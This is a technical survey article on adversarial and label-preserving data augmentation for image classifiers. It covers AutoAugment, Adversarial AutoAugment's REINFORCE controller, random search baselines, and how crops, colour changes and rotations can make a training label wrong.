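# Label-preserving adversarial data augmentation: making training images harder while keeping their class

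## Image augmentation and the assumption that labels survive it

Label-preserving adversarial data augmentation is a family of methods for training image classifiers, the programs that assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, where each copy keeps the label of its original. Adversarial augmentation picks the alterations on which the classifier currently does worst, on the theory that it learns more from hard examples than from easy ones. But some alterations make an image hard to classify by removing the object its label names. A cat can be dark, tilted and half hidden but still plainly a cat, whereas if the alteration erases the cat, the label is wrong. Label-preserving methods try to make images harder to classify while keeping their labels correct.

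### How a classifier learns from labelled images

A modern classifier is usually a neural network, a function $f_w$ with a large set of adjustable numbers $w$, its weights. It takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one probability for each class, and the probabilities sum to 1. Training compares that output with the label $y$ through the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(f_w(x), y) = -\log p_y$$

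Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is about 0.105 if the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.303 if it gives it only 0.1. The loss is zero when $p_y$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The formula uses only the probability of the labelled class, so a wrong label can penalize the network for a sensible prediction. For example, if an image of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network correctly gives "cat" a probability of only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

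Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect it, then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, and training passes through the whole collection many times. A network with millions of weights can drive its loss on the training images close to zero by memorizing them and still do badly on new ones. This failure is called overfitting, and it is why researchers report accuracy on test images kept out of training.

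Papers in this area often use three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 colour training images of 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

### Altered copies and their magnitudes

Augmentation aims to reduce overfitting by changing the training data. It replaces each training pair $(x, y)$ with $(a(x), y)$, where $a$ is some transformation of the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the single-image case as adding a perturbation to the image while keeping its label. Training usually draws a new $a$ each time an image is used, so the network rarely gets the same pixels twice and has less to memorize. The transformations also add information. For example, a mirrored cat labelled "cat" is evidence that left and right do not matter to the class.

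Image augmentation dates back to at least the 1990s, when LeNet, a character-reading network, trained on nine distorted images for each original. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to ImageNet, used random crops, mirror images and colour shifts, which cut its error by roughly 1%. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger gain of 6.8 percentage points in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a network that many augmentation papers use for testing.

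The usual operations are geometric changes (rotating, shifting, shearing, flipping), colour changes (brightness, contrast, fewer colour levels) and occlusion, which covers part of the image. Most have a magnitude, meaning the strength of the operation, such as the angle of a rotation. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) assembled 16 operations with a range of magnitudes for each, and much later work reused the list. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) widened most of the ranges considerably.

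| Operation | What it does | Range in AutoAugment | Wide range in TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Turns the image | up to 30° either way | up to 135° either way |
| Shear | Slants the image along one axis | rate up to 0.3 | rate up to 0.99 |
| Translate | Shifts the image sideways or vertically | up to 150 pixels, for images 331 pixels wide | up to 32 pixels |
| Brightness | 0 gives black, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.01 to 2 |
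| Posterize | Keeps fewer bits of colour per pixel | 4 to 8 bits | 2 to 8 bits |
| Cutout | Covers a random square with grey | side up to 60 pixels | not in the set |

Whether an operation helps may depend on the network as well as the images. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) trained two small networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with and without black cutout squares. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small local patterns, was 65.5% without the squares and 66.6% with them. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image, was 42.5% without them and 41.7% with them. Both differences are within the margin of error.

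Picking operations and magnitudes by hand takes expertise and many trial runs, so researchers began to automate the choice. AutoAugment searches for a policy, meaning a rule for drawing operations and magnitudes. A controller network proposes a policy, a small classifier trains with it, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images becomes the controller's reward. The search tests about 15,000 policies per dataset, which took some 5,000 hours of processor time for CIFAR-10. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) showed that much of this effort was unnecessary by replacing the search with random draws governed by two settings, the number of operations $N$ and one magnitude $M$ shared by all of them. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10, it reached 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 97.4% for AutoAugment, and 83.3% against 82.9% on CIFAR-100. The best $M$ grew with the size of the network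 and of the training set. TrivialAugment removes both settings by applying one random operation at one random strength to each image, and it reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on CIFAR-100.

### What the notation hides

The pair $(a(x), y)$ is sound training data only if $y$ is still the correct label for $a(x)$, and nothing in the procedure checks this. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* that schemes such as TrivialAugment rely on the class surviving every transformation, and that aggressive distortions can change it. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also relies on this assumption. It considers training sets in which some labels are wrong from the start, but assumes that augmentation introduces no further label errors.

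Few operations always preserve the label or always change it. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022) review them one by one in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* and repeatedly find that magnitude is the deciding factor. A small vertical shift is harmless, but a large one can push the object out of view. Rotations of up to about 30° help on most tasks, although turning a 6 far enough makes it a 9. The subject also matters, since mirroring is harmless for animals and vehicles but not for text, and a colour change is harmless unless colour identifies the class.

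Augmentation practice has become much less cautious, as TrivialAugment's wide ranges show. At the top setting, a 32-pixel shift moves a CIFAR image, which is 32 pixels wide, entirely out of frame. With 14 operations, two of them shifts, and 31 equally likely strengths, this happens to about one image in 217. TrivialAugment nonetheless had the best CIFAR-100 result of the three policies above, so a few blank images with their original labels evidently do little harm under a random policy. They may do more harm under a policy that selects for difficulty, because it will choose them more often.

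Even before any transformation, an image's label in the dataset can differ from its true label, which is the class the image really shows. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that several earlier studies found ambiguous classes, pictures of several objects and plain mistakes in ImageNet. An augmented copy can therefore have a wrong label that the augmentation didn't cause.

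### Three tests of whether a label survived

A transformation is label-preserving if a competent human viewer would still consider the original label correct. Müller and Hutter apply this reasoning to small rotations. People still recognize a slightly rotated object, so a network that learns to ignore the rotation generalizes as people expect. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, likewise bases its definition on the true answer and explicitly not on any assumption about the model. Human judgment is the test that ultimately matters, but it is far too slow to apply to millions of altered images during training, so researchers use a classifier instead.

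One substitute is a classifier trained beforehand, whose weights stay fixed. If it still assigns $y$ to $a(x)$, the copy passes. Fast AutoAugment, a successor to AutoAugment that needs less compute, works on this principle. It trains a network on unaltered images and keeps the transformations under which that network stays accurate. Müller and Hutter reason that if the network still classifies the altered images correctly, they probably lie within the class, at least as the network approximates it.

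The other substitute is the target model, the classifier in training. Its loss on $a(x)$ requires no extra computation, because training computes it anyway. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) seeks transformations that raise this loss, an aim that Müller and Hutter point out is opposite to Fast AutoAugment's. Fast AutoAugment counts low accuracy on altered images against a transformation, while Adversarial AutoAugment counts it in the transformation's favour. Which interpretation is right depends on why the accuracy is low, which can't be determined from the accuracy alone.

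A fixed classifier often fails on images that still show their class because its training data contained nothing like them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LAION-C* by distorting ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as scattering patches of other images over them ("stickers") or rebuilding them from tiles of unrelated pictures ("mosaic"). They then had a large network sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes. Its accuracy was 24.6% on stickers and 45.2% on mosaics, and rose to 67.4% and 80.6% after further training on other photographs with the same distortions. Many of the images that the network first got wrong therefore still contained enough information to classify them, but a filter based on the original network would have discarded them.

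The human test also doesn't measure how much information about the class remains in an image. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best participants on most of the distortions, by a wide margin on stickers. The researchers suspect that the retrained network relied on cues that people do not use. So an image can fail the human test and still contain usable information about its class. Whether networks should be trained to use such cues is a separate question, because a network that does so is not obviously learning what a cat looks like.

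An image can also keep nearly the same response from an ordinary classifier while becoming hard for people to recognize. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method for generating images that differ from a reference picture but produce nearly the same response in a network. People asked to classify these images recognized those made with an ordinary network significantly less often than those made with a network made robust to adversarial attack.

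Part of the explanation is that people and networks use different evidence. King and colleagues covered parts of 80 ImageNet photographs with bars that were black or matched a colour from the object or the scene. Their 165 human participants did slightly worse with scene-coloured bars (85.5%) than with black ones (87.4%), whereas classical convolutional networks did worst with black. The human difference is small, and the percentages are not comparable across the two groups because people judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of thing while the networks chose among 1,000 classes. The reversal in direction is harder to dismiss. Siedel and colleagues found the same mismatch when they looked for a curve of how recognizable an image remains as it rotates. The curve from studies of human vision differed markedly from that of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had never trained on rotations,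 so the maximum angle for augmentation depends on which curve is used.

The target model is the least reliable of the three for checking labels, because its predictions change with every training step. Early on, it misclassifies unaltered images as well as altered ones. A high loss can come from an untrained network or an unfamiliar view as well as from a ruined image. Later, the model may give a low loss on a copy labeled "cat" that no longer shows a cat, because it has memorized a nearly identical copy with that label.

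### Training against the worst case

Adversarial augmentation uses the target model's loss anyway, as the thing to maximize. Blaas and colleagues write the objective in its plainest form, here with $A$ for the search space, the set of operations and strengths from which transformations may come:

$$\min_w \; \max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f_w(a(x)), y)\,\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average loss over the training images after transformation $a$. The maximization finds the $a$ that makes this average as large as possible. The minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, and the two steps alternate during training. Here, one transformation applies to the whole training set. A method can also choose a separate transformation for each image, which moves the maximization inside the average.

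That per-image version comes from research on security. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it with $x + \delta$ in place of $a(x)$, where $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values within a strict limit. An attacker holds the weights fixed and solves only the inner problem, looking for a $\delta$ that makes the network predict a different class but is too small for a person to notice. Standard adversarial training also solves the outer problem, adjusting the weights so that no such $\delta$ works. Adversarial augmentation uses the same structure to improve accuracy on ordinary new photographs. It needs large, visible changes, because imperceptible ones don't widen the range of cats on which the network trains.

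This difference in size makes the label a problem. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit to capture perceptual similarity, so a person would give $x + \delta$ the same label as $x$. Strong rotations, shifts and occlusions may change the label a person would give, but the objective only includes the original label $y$. Suppose two altered CIFAR-10 images, a steeply tilted cat and a blank frame, each have a loss of 2.3. The maximization ranks them equally. With training, the loss on the tilted cat may fall to 0.1. But if the blank frames come equally from all ten classes, the model can do no better than give every class a probability of 0.1, so their average loss stays at 2.3 and the maximization then picks the blank frame.

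## Searching for the transformations a classifier finds hardest

The search will choose a blank image only if it finds the transformation with the highest loss. *Adversarial AutoAugment*, which Huawei researchers published in 2019, stops well short of that maximum. It trains a second network to propose transformations and gradually steers it towards those that raise the target model's loss. The method beat earlier ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two years later, an experiment that did find the maximum showed no clear advantage over random transformations. Any conclusion about whether hardness itself helps depends largely on how one reconciles these two results.

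### How Adversarial AutoAugment proposes and grades policies

The search space is AutoAugment's with one simplification. It has 16 operations with 10 magnitudes each. Two operations in a fixed order make a sub-policy, and five sub-policies make a policy. Each image receives one of the five at random. AutoAugment also gave every operation a probability of being skipped. Adversarial AutoAugment drops this setting because its effect takes several passes over the data to show, which would delay feedback to the search. That leaves ten slots with 160 options each:

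$$(16 \times 10)^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{22} \text{ possible policies}$$

The controller that fills these slots is a recurrent network, which makes its choices in sequence and feeds each one into the next. It makes 20 choices per policy, an operation and a magnitude for each slot. For each choice, the controller assigns every option a probability and samples one, so the probability of the whole policy is the product of the probabilities of the 20 sampled options.

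One epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, then goes as follows:

1. The controller draws $M = 8$ policies.
2. The training program makes eight copies of every batch and alters each copy with a different policy. A batch of 2,048 ImageNet photographs becomes 16,384 images.
3. The target model takes one gradient step on the average loss over all the copies.
4. The loss on each copy, averaged over the epoch, becomes the reward of the policy that produced it.
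5. At the end of the epoch, the controller's weights change so that high-reward policies become more likely, and the controller draws eight new ones.

Grading adds almost no computation to training, so nearly all of the extra computation comes from the eight copies. The researchers tried between 2 and 32 copies on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy rose quickly up to eight and barely improved beyond that.

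### The REINFORCE gradient

The target model can learn by gradient descent because its loss changes smoothly with its weights. But nobody can calculate how a slight change in the controller's weights would alter the pixels and therefore the loss, because the controller outputs a discrete choice such as "rotate, level 7", and some of the operations, such as rounding colour values, have no useful gradient either.

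REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, avoids the problem by adjusting the probabilities of the choices. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a controller with weights $\theta$ proposes policy $\tau$, and $L(\tau)$ the target model's average loss under that policy. The controller should maximize its expected loss:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, L(\tau)$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is itself an expected value, which a few sampled policies can estimate:

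$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, L(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m \nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

Here $L_m$ is the measured loss under the $m$-th sampled policy and $p_m$ is that policy's probability. The image operations have dropped out of the calculation, except for the loss they produced. In practice the method replaces $L_m$ with a normalized value $\tilde{L}_m$, which compares each policy with the others in the same epoch. Without this step, every sampled policy would become more likely merely because the controller had sampled it, since cross-entropy is never negative. The update from epoch $e$ to the next, with step size $\beta$, is:

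$$\theta_{e+1} = \theta_e + \beta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde{L}_m \nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

Suppose a toy controller has a single weight $\theta$ and two policies, a gentle one (A) and a harsh one (B), with $p_B = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $p_A = 1 - p_B$. At $\theta = 0$ each has a probability of 0.5. The controller draws each once, and the losses are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B. Subtracting the mean (1.2) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.4), a common way to normalize, gives −1 and +1. The slopes of $\log p_A$ and $\log p_B$ at this point are −0.5 and +0.5, so the gradient estimate is:

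$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1)(-0.5) + (+1)(+0.5)\big] = 0.5$$

With $\beta = 0.4$, $\theta$ rises to 0.2 and the probability of B rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. The update would be the same whether B tilted each cat steeply or pushed it out of the frame.

The method protects labels only through its choice of magnitudes, which the researchers kept in "a moderate range" so that training would converge. A search of this kind can collapse without tuned ranges. They also added a small penalty that keeps the controller's entropy high, so that it doesn't settle too quickly on a few choices.

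On CIFAR-10, high magnitudes became more common as training went on, but low ones kept a considerable share throughout. The paper interprets this as a sign that the controller was not simply spoiling the images. But it also reports that Sample Pairing was among the operations whose share grew. This operation blends a second training image into the first and keeps only the first one's label. Blending a dog into a picture labelled "cat" raises the loss even for a model that recognizes both animals.

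### What the search gained, and what it cost

For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the error on ImageNet.

| Transformations | Copies of each image | Learning-rate schedule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 1 | step | 23.69% |
| Standard crops and flips | 8 | cosine | 22.70% |
| Random policies | 8 | cosine | 21.68% |
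| Adversarial policies | 8 | cosine | 20.60% |

The first reduction, of 0.99 points, may come from the seven added copies, from a change in the learning rate schedule, or from both. The learning rate is the size of each gradient step. A step schedule cuts it abruptly at fixed times, while a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly, and this difference alone can affect accuracy. The other two comparisons keep the number of copies and the schedule the same. Random policies give a further reduction of 1.02 points, and adversarial policies another 1.08.

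Searching for harder transformations accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement. The comparison with AutoAugment, whose error was 22.37%, makes the search's contribution look larger, because random policies with eight copies already beat AutoAugment by 0.69 points.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the paper reports that AutoAugment takes 15,000 processor-hours of search and 160 of training, while Adversarial AutoAugment takes 1,280 in all, about a twelfth as much. But its training alone takes eight times as many processor-hours as AutoAugment's, because it uses eight augmented copies of each image. It finishes in the same single day only if eight times as many processors are available. An AutoAugment policy can also be reused, so the search is run only once, and by these figures AutoAugment uses less compute overall from the fourteenth network onwards. Random policies with eight copies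 need about as much compute as adversarial ones, so the saving over AutoAugment is not a reason to choose hard transformations.

### Solving the maximization exactly

In a short workshop paper, Blaas and colleagues tested whether the hardest transformations are the best for training. They solved the inner maximization exactly, so that the target model trained on the transformation with the highest loss. This brought no clear advantage over random transformations.

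Blaas and colleagues conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment works well because the randomness of its controller introduces a mild curriculum, in which training moves from easy examples to difficult ones.

Adversarial AutoAugment trains its controller to maximize the expected loss $J$, which is an average over policies, and each policy's loss is an average over its five sub-policies. Since an average cannot exceed its largest member, the best possible controller at any given moment would propose only the hardest sub-policy, a single pair of operations, for every image. The augmentation would then have no variety. Adversarial AutoAugment can therefore work as an augmentation method only while its controller falls short of maximizing $J$.

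The controller has too little opportunity to learn to home in on the worst case. ImageNet training lasts 120 epochs, which allows 120 controller updates and 960 sampled policies out of some $10^{22}$. The controller's published learning rate is 0.00035, which with its optimizer is roughly the most a weight moves in one update. That comes to about 0.04 per weight over the whole training, although small changes to many weights can add up.

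Even so, randomness cannot be the whole explanation. If the controller's drift made no difference, random policies would have matched it in the ImageNet ablation, but they were 1.08 points worse, and the reported uncertainty on the adversarial result is only 0.15 points. The two methods also expose the target model to different amounts of hard data. With eight copies, a ruinous policy affects one eighth of the images in each gradient step, whereas exact maximization trains the model only on the current worst case. The exact experiment suggests that always choosing the hardest transformation is no clear improvement on choosing at random, but it does not settle whether a mild preference for harder ones is useful.

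The curriculum half of the conjecture has weaker support, because Blaas and colleagues also tried simple curricula and found random transformations competitive with them. The debate still lacks an ImageNet run with eight copies of each image, random operations, and magnitudes that rise on the controller's schedule. If that run matched 20.60%, it would show that only the rising magnitudes mattered, not the target model's particular weaknesses.

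The original paper reports the closest experiment to this control. The researchers recorded the policies from ResNet-50's training and replayed them for other networks, so those networks' weaknesses could not influence the choice of policies. ResNet-50-D, a modified version, had an error of 20.20% with the replayed policies and 20.00% with its own search. For the much deeper ResNet-200, the errors were 19.05% and 18.68%. The replayed policies kept most of the benefit, which suggests that the schedule matters more than tailoring the policies to each network, although related networks may share weaknesses. More of the benefit was lost when the policies were transferred to CIFAR-10, where both the images and the network were different. The error there was 2.45%, compared with 1.90% for a separate search.

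### Random policies with the same number of copies

Müller and Hutter trained TrivialAugment with the same settings as Adversarial AutoAugment, including eight augmented copies of each image. On a Wide-ResNet-28-10, TrivialAugment reached 98.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.62% on CIFAR-100. They compared these results with the published figures for Adversarial AutoAugment, 98.10% and 84.51%, because its original code was not available. The differences are within the margin of error. TrivialAugment also used its wider range of strengths, so strong random transformations matched a learned choice among moderate ones.

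In *Deep AutoAugment*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) improved on that TrivialAugment result by tuning the learning rate, the length of training and one other setting. Their own method favours transformations whose gradients point in the same direction as those of unaltered images, which is nearly the opposite of searching for hardness. With eight copies of each image, it beat both tuned TrivialAugment and the published figures for Adversarial AutoAugment. They did not tune the adversarial method, which might rank higher if tuned, but nothing in the experiment suggests that hardness is necessary for a good result.

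*LatentAugment* (Kuriyama, 2023) makes six copies of each image, each with a randomly drawn policy, and weights their losses so that harder copies count for more. A parameter $\sigma$ controls how strongly the weighting favors harder copies, and as it approaches zero, only the hardest copy counts. With a Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, training on the hardest copy alone gave 96.71% accuracy, while training on all six with $\sigma = 1$ gave 97.19%.

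This result most likely means that training on several varied copies helps, rather than moderate hardness itself, and that discarding all but the hardest copy loses most of the benefit. Under the formula for the weights, the hardest copy at $\sigma = 1$ can count at most 2.7 times as much as the easiest, and the ratio is usually far smaller, so this setting is close to a plain average of six random copies. Kuriyama also found that $\sigma$ had little effect on accuracy unless it was near zero.

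### Random and evolutionary search over sequences

In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) search without a controller. They look for the short sequence, or tuple, of transformations that most reduces a classifier's accuracy when applied to a whole set of images. They score each tuple using only the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, so the search needs no gradients or access to the classifier's weights. Their search space has 211 settings of colour and contrast operations, which gives about 9.4 million tuples of three.

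Random search draws tuples of transformations, measures the classifier's accuracy on each and keeps the tuple with the lowest. Evolutionary search starts with ten random tuples and improves them over generations. It picks parents with probability inversely proportional to the classifier's accuracy, so more damaging tuples are picked more often. It then cuts two parents at a random position, swaps their ends, and replaces each transformation with a random one with 10% probability.

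On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a small network classified 99.3% of the unaltered images correctly. The worst of 10,000 random tuples reduced this to 16.0% on average. The best of six evolutionary search runs, each with 1,000 evaluations, reduced it to 12.2%. Most random tuples lowered accuracy only a little, so training on random draws would seldom include the damaging ones.

To train against these weaknesses, Volpi and Murino keep a growing list of tuples that starts with "no change". The classifier trains for a while on images transformed by tuples drawn uniformly from the list. A search then finds the tuple on which it now does worst and adds it to the list. After 100 searches, the latest worst case is only one of 101 entries, so this training is much milder than the exact maximization of Blaas and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on images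 from a different source.

| Trained on → tested on | No augmentation search or random tuples | Random tuples | Tuples from random search | Tuples from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| MNIST → house numbers (SVHN) | 36.5% | 39.5% | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → photographs from STL | 46.6% | 50.3% | 52.6% | 53.4% |

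The search makes almost no difference on ordinary test images. On unfamiliar ones, it beats random tuples by 9 points for house numbers and by 3 for STL. The house-number result is more trustworthy because all the networks trained for the same number of steps. For the STL result, the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and those using the search trained for 500 epochs before their learning rate began to fall, while the others trained for 200 in total. Hardness may still help more on images that differ from the training set than on the standard benchmarks, where most of the dispute has taken place.

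Volpi and Murino acknowledge that a proper formulation would require an oracle, an ideal judge, to classify each image the same way before and after transformation, and that they impose no such constraint. They rely instead on colour operations and short tuples to preserve labels, which does not always work. When they tested a face detector with tuples of five operations, evolutionary search cut the detection rate from 87.8% to 17.4%. The detector tended to fail where operations that are harmless individually had combined to damage or hide features such as the nose.

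### Choosing for each image

Recent work has moved from one transformation for the whole training set to a separate choice for each image. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *ActiveAugment*, create one candidate per operation for every image in a batch, score them all with the current target model and train on the highest scorer alongside the original. For image $i$ and operation $k$ the score is:

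$$s_{ik} = \frac{d_{ik}}{\bar{d}_k}\, u_{ik}$$

The term $u_{ik}$ is the model's uncertainty about the altered image, and $d_{ik}$ is the distance that the operation moves the image in the model's internal representation. Dividing by $\bar{d}_k$, the average distance for that operation across the batch, removes the advantage of operations that move every image far. The score does not use the label, so a ruined image can still get the highest score if the model is uncertain about it. The paper states that the method assumes the operations preserve labels and does not check that they do. In tests on eight sets of natural and medical images, the method outperformed AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment on images altered in controlled ways, most clearly when labelled images were scarce.

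*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic design of Adversarial AutoAugment but adds a penalty for distorting an image's structure. The task is to locate seedlings in field photographs with glare and deep shadow. A policy network looks at each photograph and proposes transformations, and its reward combines the detector's loss with this penalty. The detector scored 91.6% on a standard measure of precision, 0.9 points above the baseline and 0.2 above the best earlier method. The penalty discourages transformations that destroy the image, but a photograph can keep its overall structure and still lose a seedling a few pixels wide.

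### Transformations written by a language model

All these searches choose from a predefined list of operations. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) instead had language models write the transformations as short programs. They used two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OlympicCoder-7B, both as released and after fine-tuning on pairs of programs in which the second had given higher accuracy than the first. For comparison, a brute-force search tried 6,000 random combinations of ready-made operations per dataset.

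The goal here is accuracy rather than hardness. Each program's score came from a classifier trained with it for one epoch. The ten best programs from each source then went through a full 20-epoch training run, and the table shows the best result.

| Source of the transformations | Programs tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 76.56% | 43.42% | 93.45% |
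| AutoAugment | 1 | 75.37% | 41.76% | 94.80% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 80.37% | 48.10% | 94.74% |
| Brute-force search | 6,000 | 81.15% | 50.27% | 93.94% |
| OlympicCoder, as released | 10 | 87.28% | 54.44% | 94.15% |
| OlympicCoder, further trained | 270 | 86.26% | 48.73% | 95.41% |
| Qwen, as released | 10 | 81.40% | 58.25% | 93.57% |
| Qwen, further trained | 270 | 88.77% | 49.13% | 95.88% |

A language model wrote the best program for every dataset. On CIFAR-100, for example, ten programs from an unmodified model, scored in about nine minutes of processor time, beat a brute-force search that took 94 processor-hours by 8 points. The further-trained models save less computation than they appear to, because their training examples came from the brute-force search.

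It is uncertain how much of this credit belongs to the language models. The one-epoch score was an unreliable predictor of final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.756 on SVHN but almost exactly zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the main network. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, training without augmentation gave 58.3% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for TrivialAugment, but after 20 epochs TrivialAugment was ahead. Brute-force search used this score to pick ten programs out of 6,000, so it would have favoured transformations that are easy to learn from quickly. The unmodified language models produced only ten programs each, so all of them could go on to full training. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the obvious control, ten programs drawn at random from the 6,000. Every result also comes from a single run, and training lasted 20 epochs, a tenth of the usual length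 on CIFAR-10, which puts strong random policies at a disadvantage.

Scoring by accuracy has one advantage over scoring by loss. A transformation that erases the cat makes the classifier worse at recognizing cats, so it lowers the program's score, whereas a search for hard transformations would score it highly. However, scoring by accuracy requires training a new classifier for every candidate.

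## How a transformed image loses its class

Semantic drift is the loss or change of the content that defines an image's class. A transformation can cause it in several ways, some more damaging than others. It can erase the cat from a cat photo, turn the image into a member of another class, remove a cue such as colour that the class depends on, or leave the object recognizable but make its label only one of several that fit.

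### Four kinds of semantic drift

Blackout and heavy noise erase content, but random cropping is probably the most common reason an ImageNet image loses its class. The standard crop takes a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and enlarges it. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 such crops from each of 50,000 photographs and compared them with boxes marking the labelled objects. The crop missed the object completely in 8% of cases. The area shared by crop and box exceeded half of the area they covered together in only 23.5% of cases. The 23.5% figure overstates the problem, because a close-up of a cat's face still shows a cat even though it shares little area with a box around the whole animal.

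*ForAug* (2025) describes a method that cuts objects out of photographs and pastes them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy held steady when the cut was outside the object's outline, but fell when it went inside and removed parts of the object. The surroundings also help a classifier recognize an object. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that the accuracy of EVA-02, a large classifier, dropped by 33.5% on tight crops around 96,051 objects in ImageNet photographs. Extending the crops as far as possible without touching another object recovered about 10%. Some of the cropped objects were small and incidental, but a person would presumably recognize many that the classifier missed.

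A crop can also change the class. Yun and colleagues show a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. A crop that shows only the barn would still be labelled "ox", although the correct label would be "barn".

Colour changes can remove a cue to the class while leaving the outline intact. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes and RandAugment often increased confusion between classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. RandAugment can also do harm on medical images, where small differences in appearance may determine the diagnosis.

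In the mildest case, the label is still correct but is no longer the only correct one. A photograph labelled "academic gown" may also show a mortarboard, the flat cap worn with it. If a crop keeps the cap and only a little of the gown, both labels fit. It makes sense here to soften the label, so that the model is not trained to be completely certain of it. But a softened label is still wrong if the crop removes the gown entirely.

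### Turning a 6 into a 9

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and every 9 is exactly a 6 turned upside down. Augmentation rotates each image by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. An upright 6 can now arise in two equally likely ways, from an unrotated 6 with the label 6 or from a 9 turned by 180° with the label 9. If the classifier gives "6" a probability of $p$ and "9" the rest, its average loss on this picture is:

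$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.693. A larger network or longer training cannot reduce it further, because nothing in the pixels predicts the label. Yun and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why a network trained on photographs with two plausible labels tends to split its prediction between them.

Narrowing the range of angles reduces the conflict. If rotations go up to $a$ degrees in either direction, the 6s cover all orientations within $a$ of upright and the 9s cover all those within $a$ of upside down. These ranges overlap only if $a$ exceeds 90°, and the share of copies in the overlap is then $2 - 180/a$.

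| Range of rotation | Copies that could be either digit | Best possible accuracy | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 90° either way | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| up to 120° | 50% | 75% | 0.35 |
| up to 135° | 67% | 67% | 0.46 |
| up to 180° | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |

An exactly upright 6 is ambiguous only in the last row. The 135° row uses TrivialAugment's widest rotation, but TrivialAugment rotates only about one image in 14, so most training images that look like a 9 would still be real 9s, and the best classifier would label them 9s.

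Real handwriting is also less symmetrical than this. In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020), a network reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST digits rotated to every angle. About a fifth of those digits are 6s and 9s, so if the two were indistinguishable, accuracy could not go much above 90%. The network must have found differences in the strokes. A person shown one of these digits without knowing which way up it goes might well miss them.

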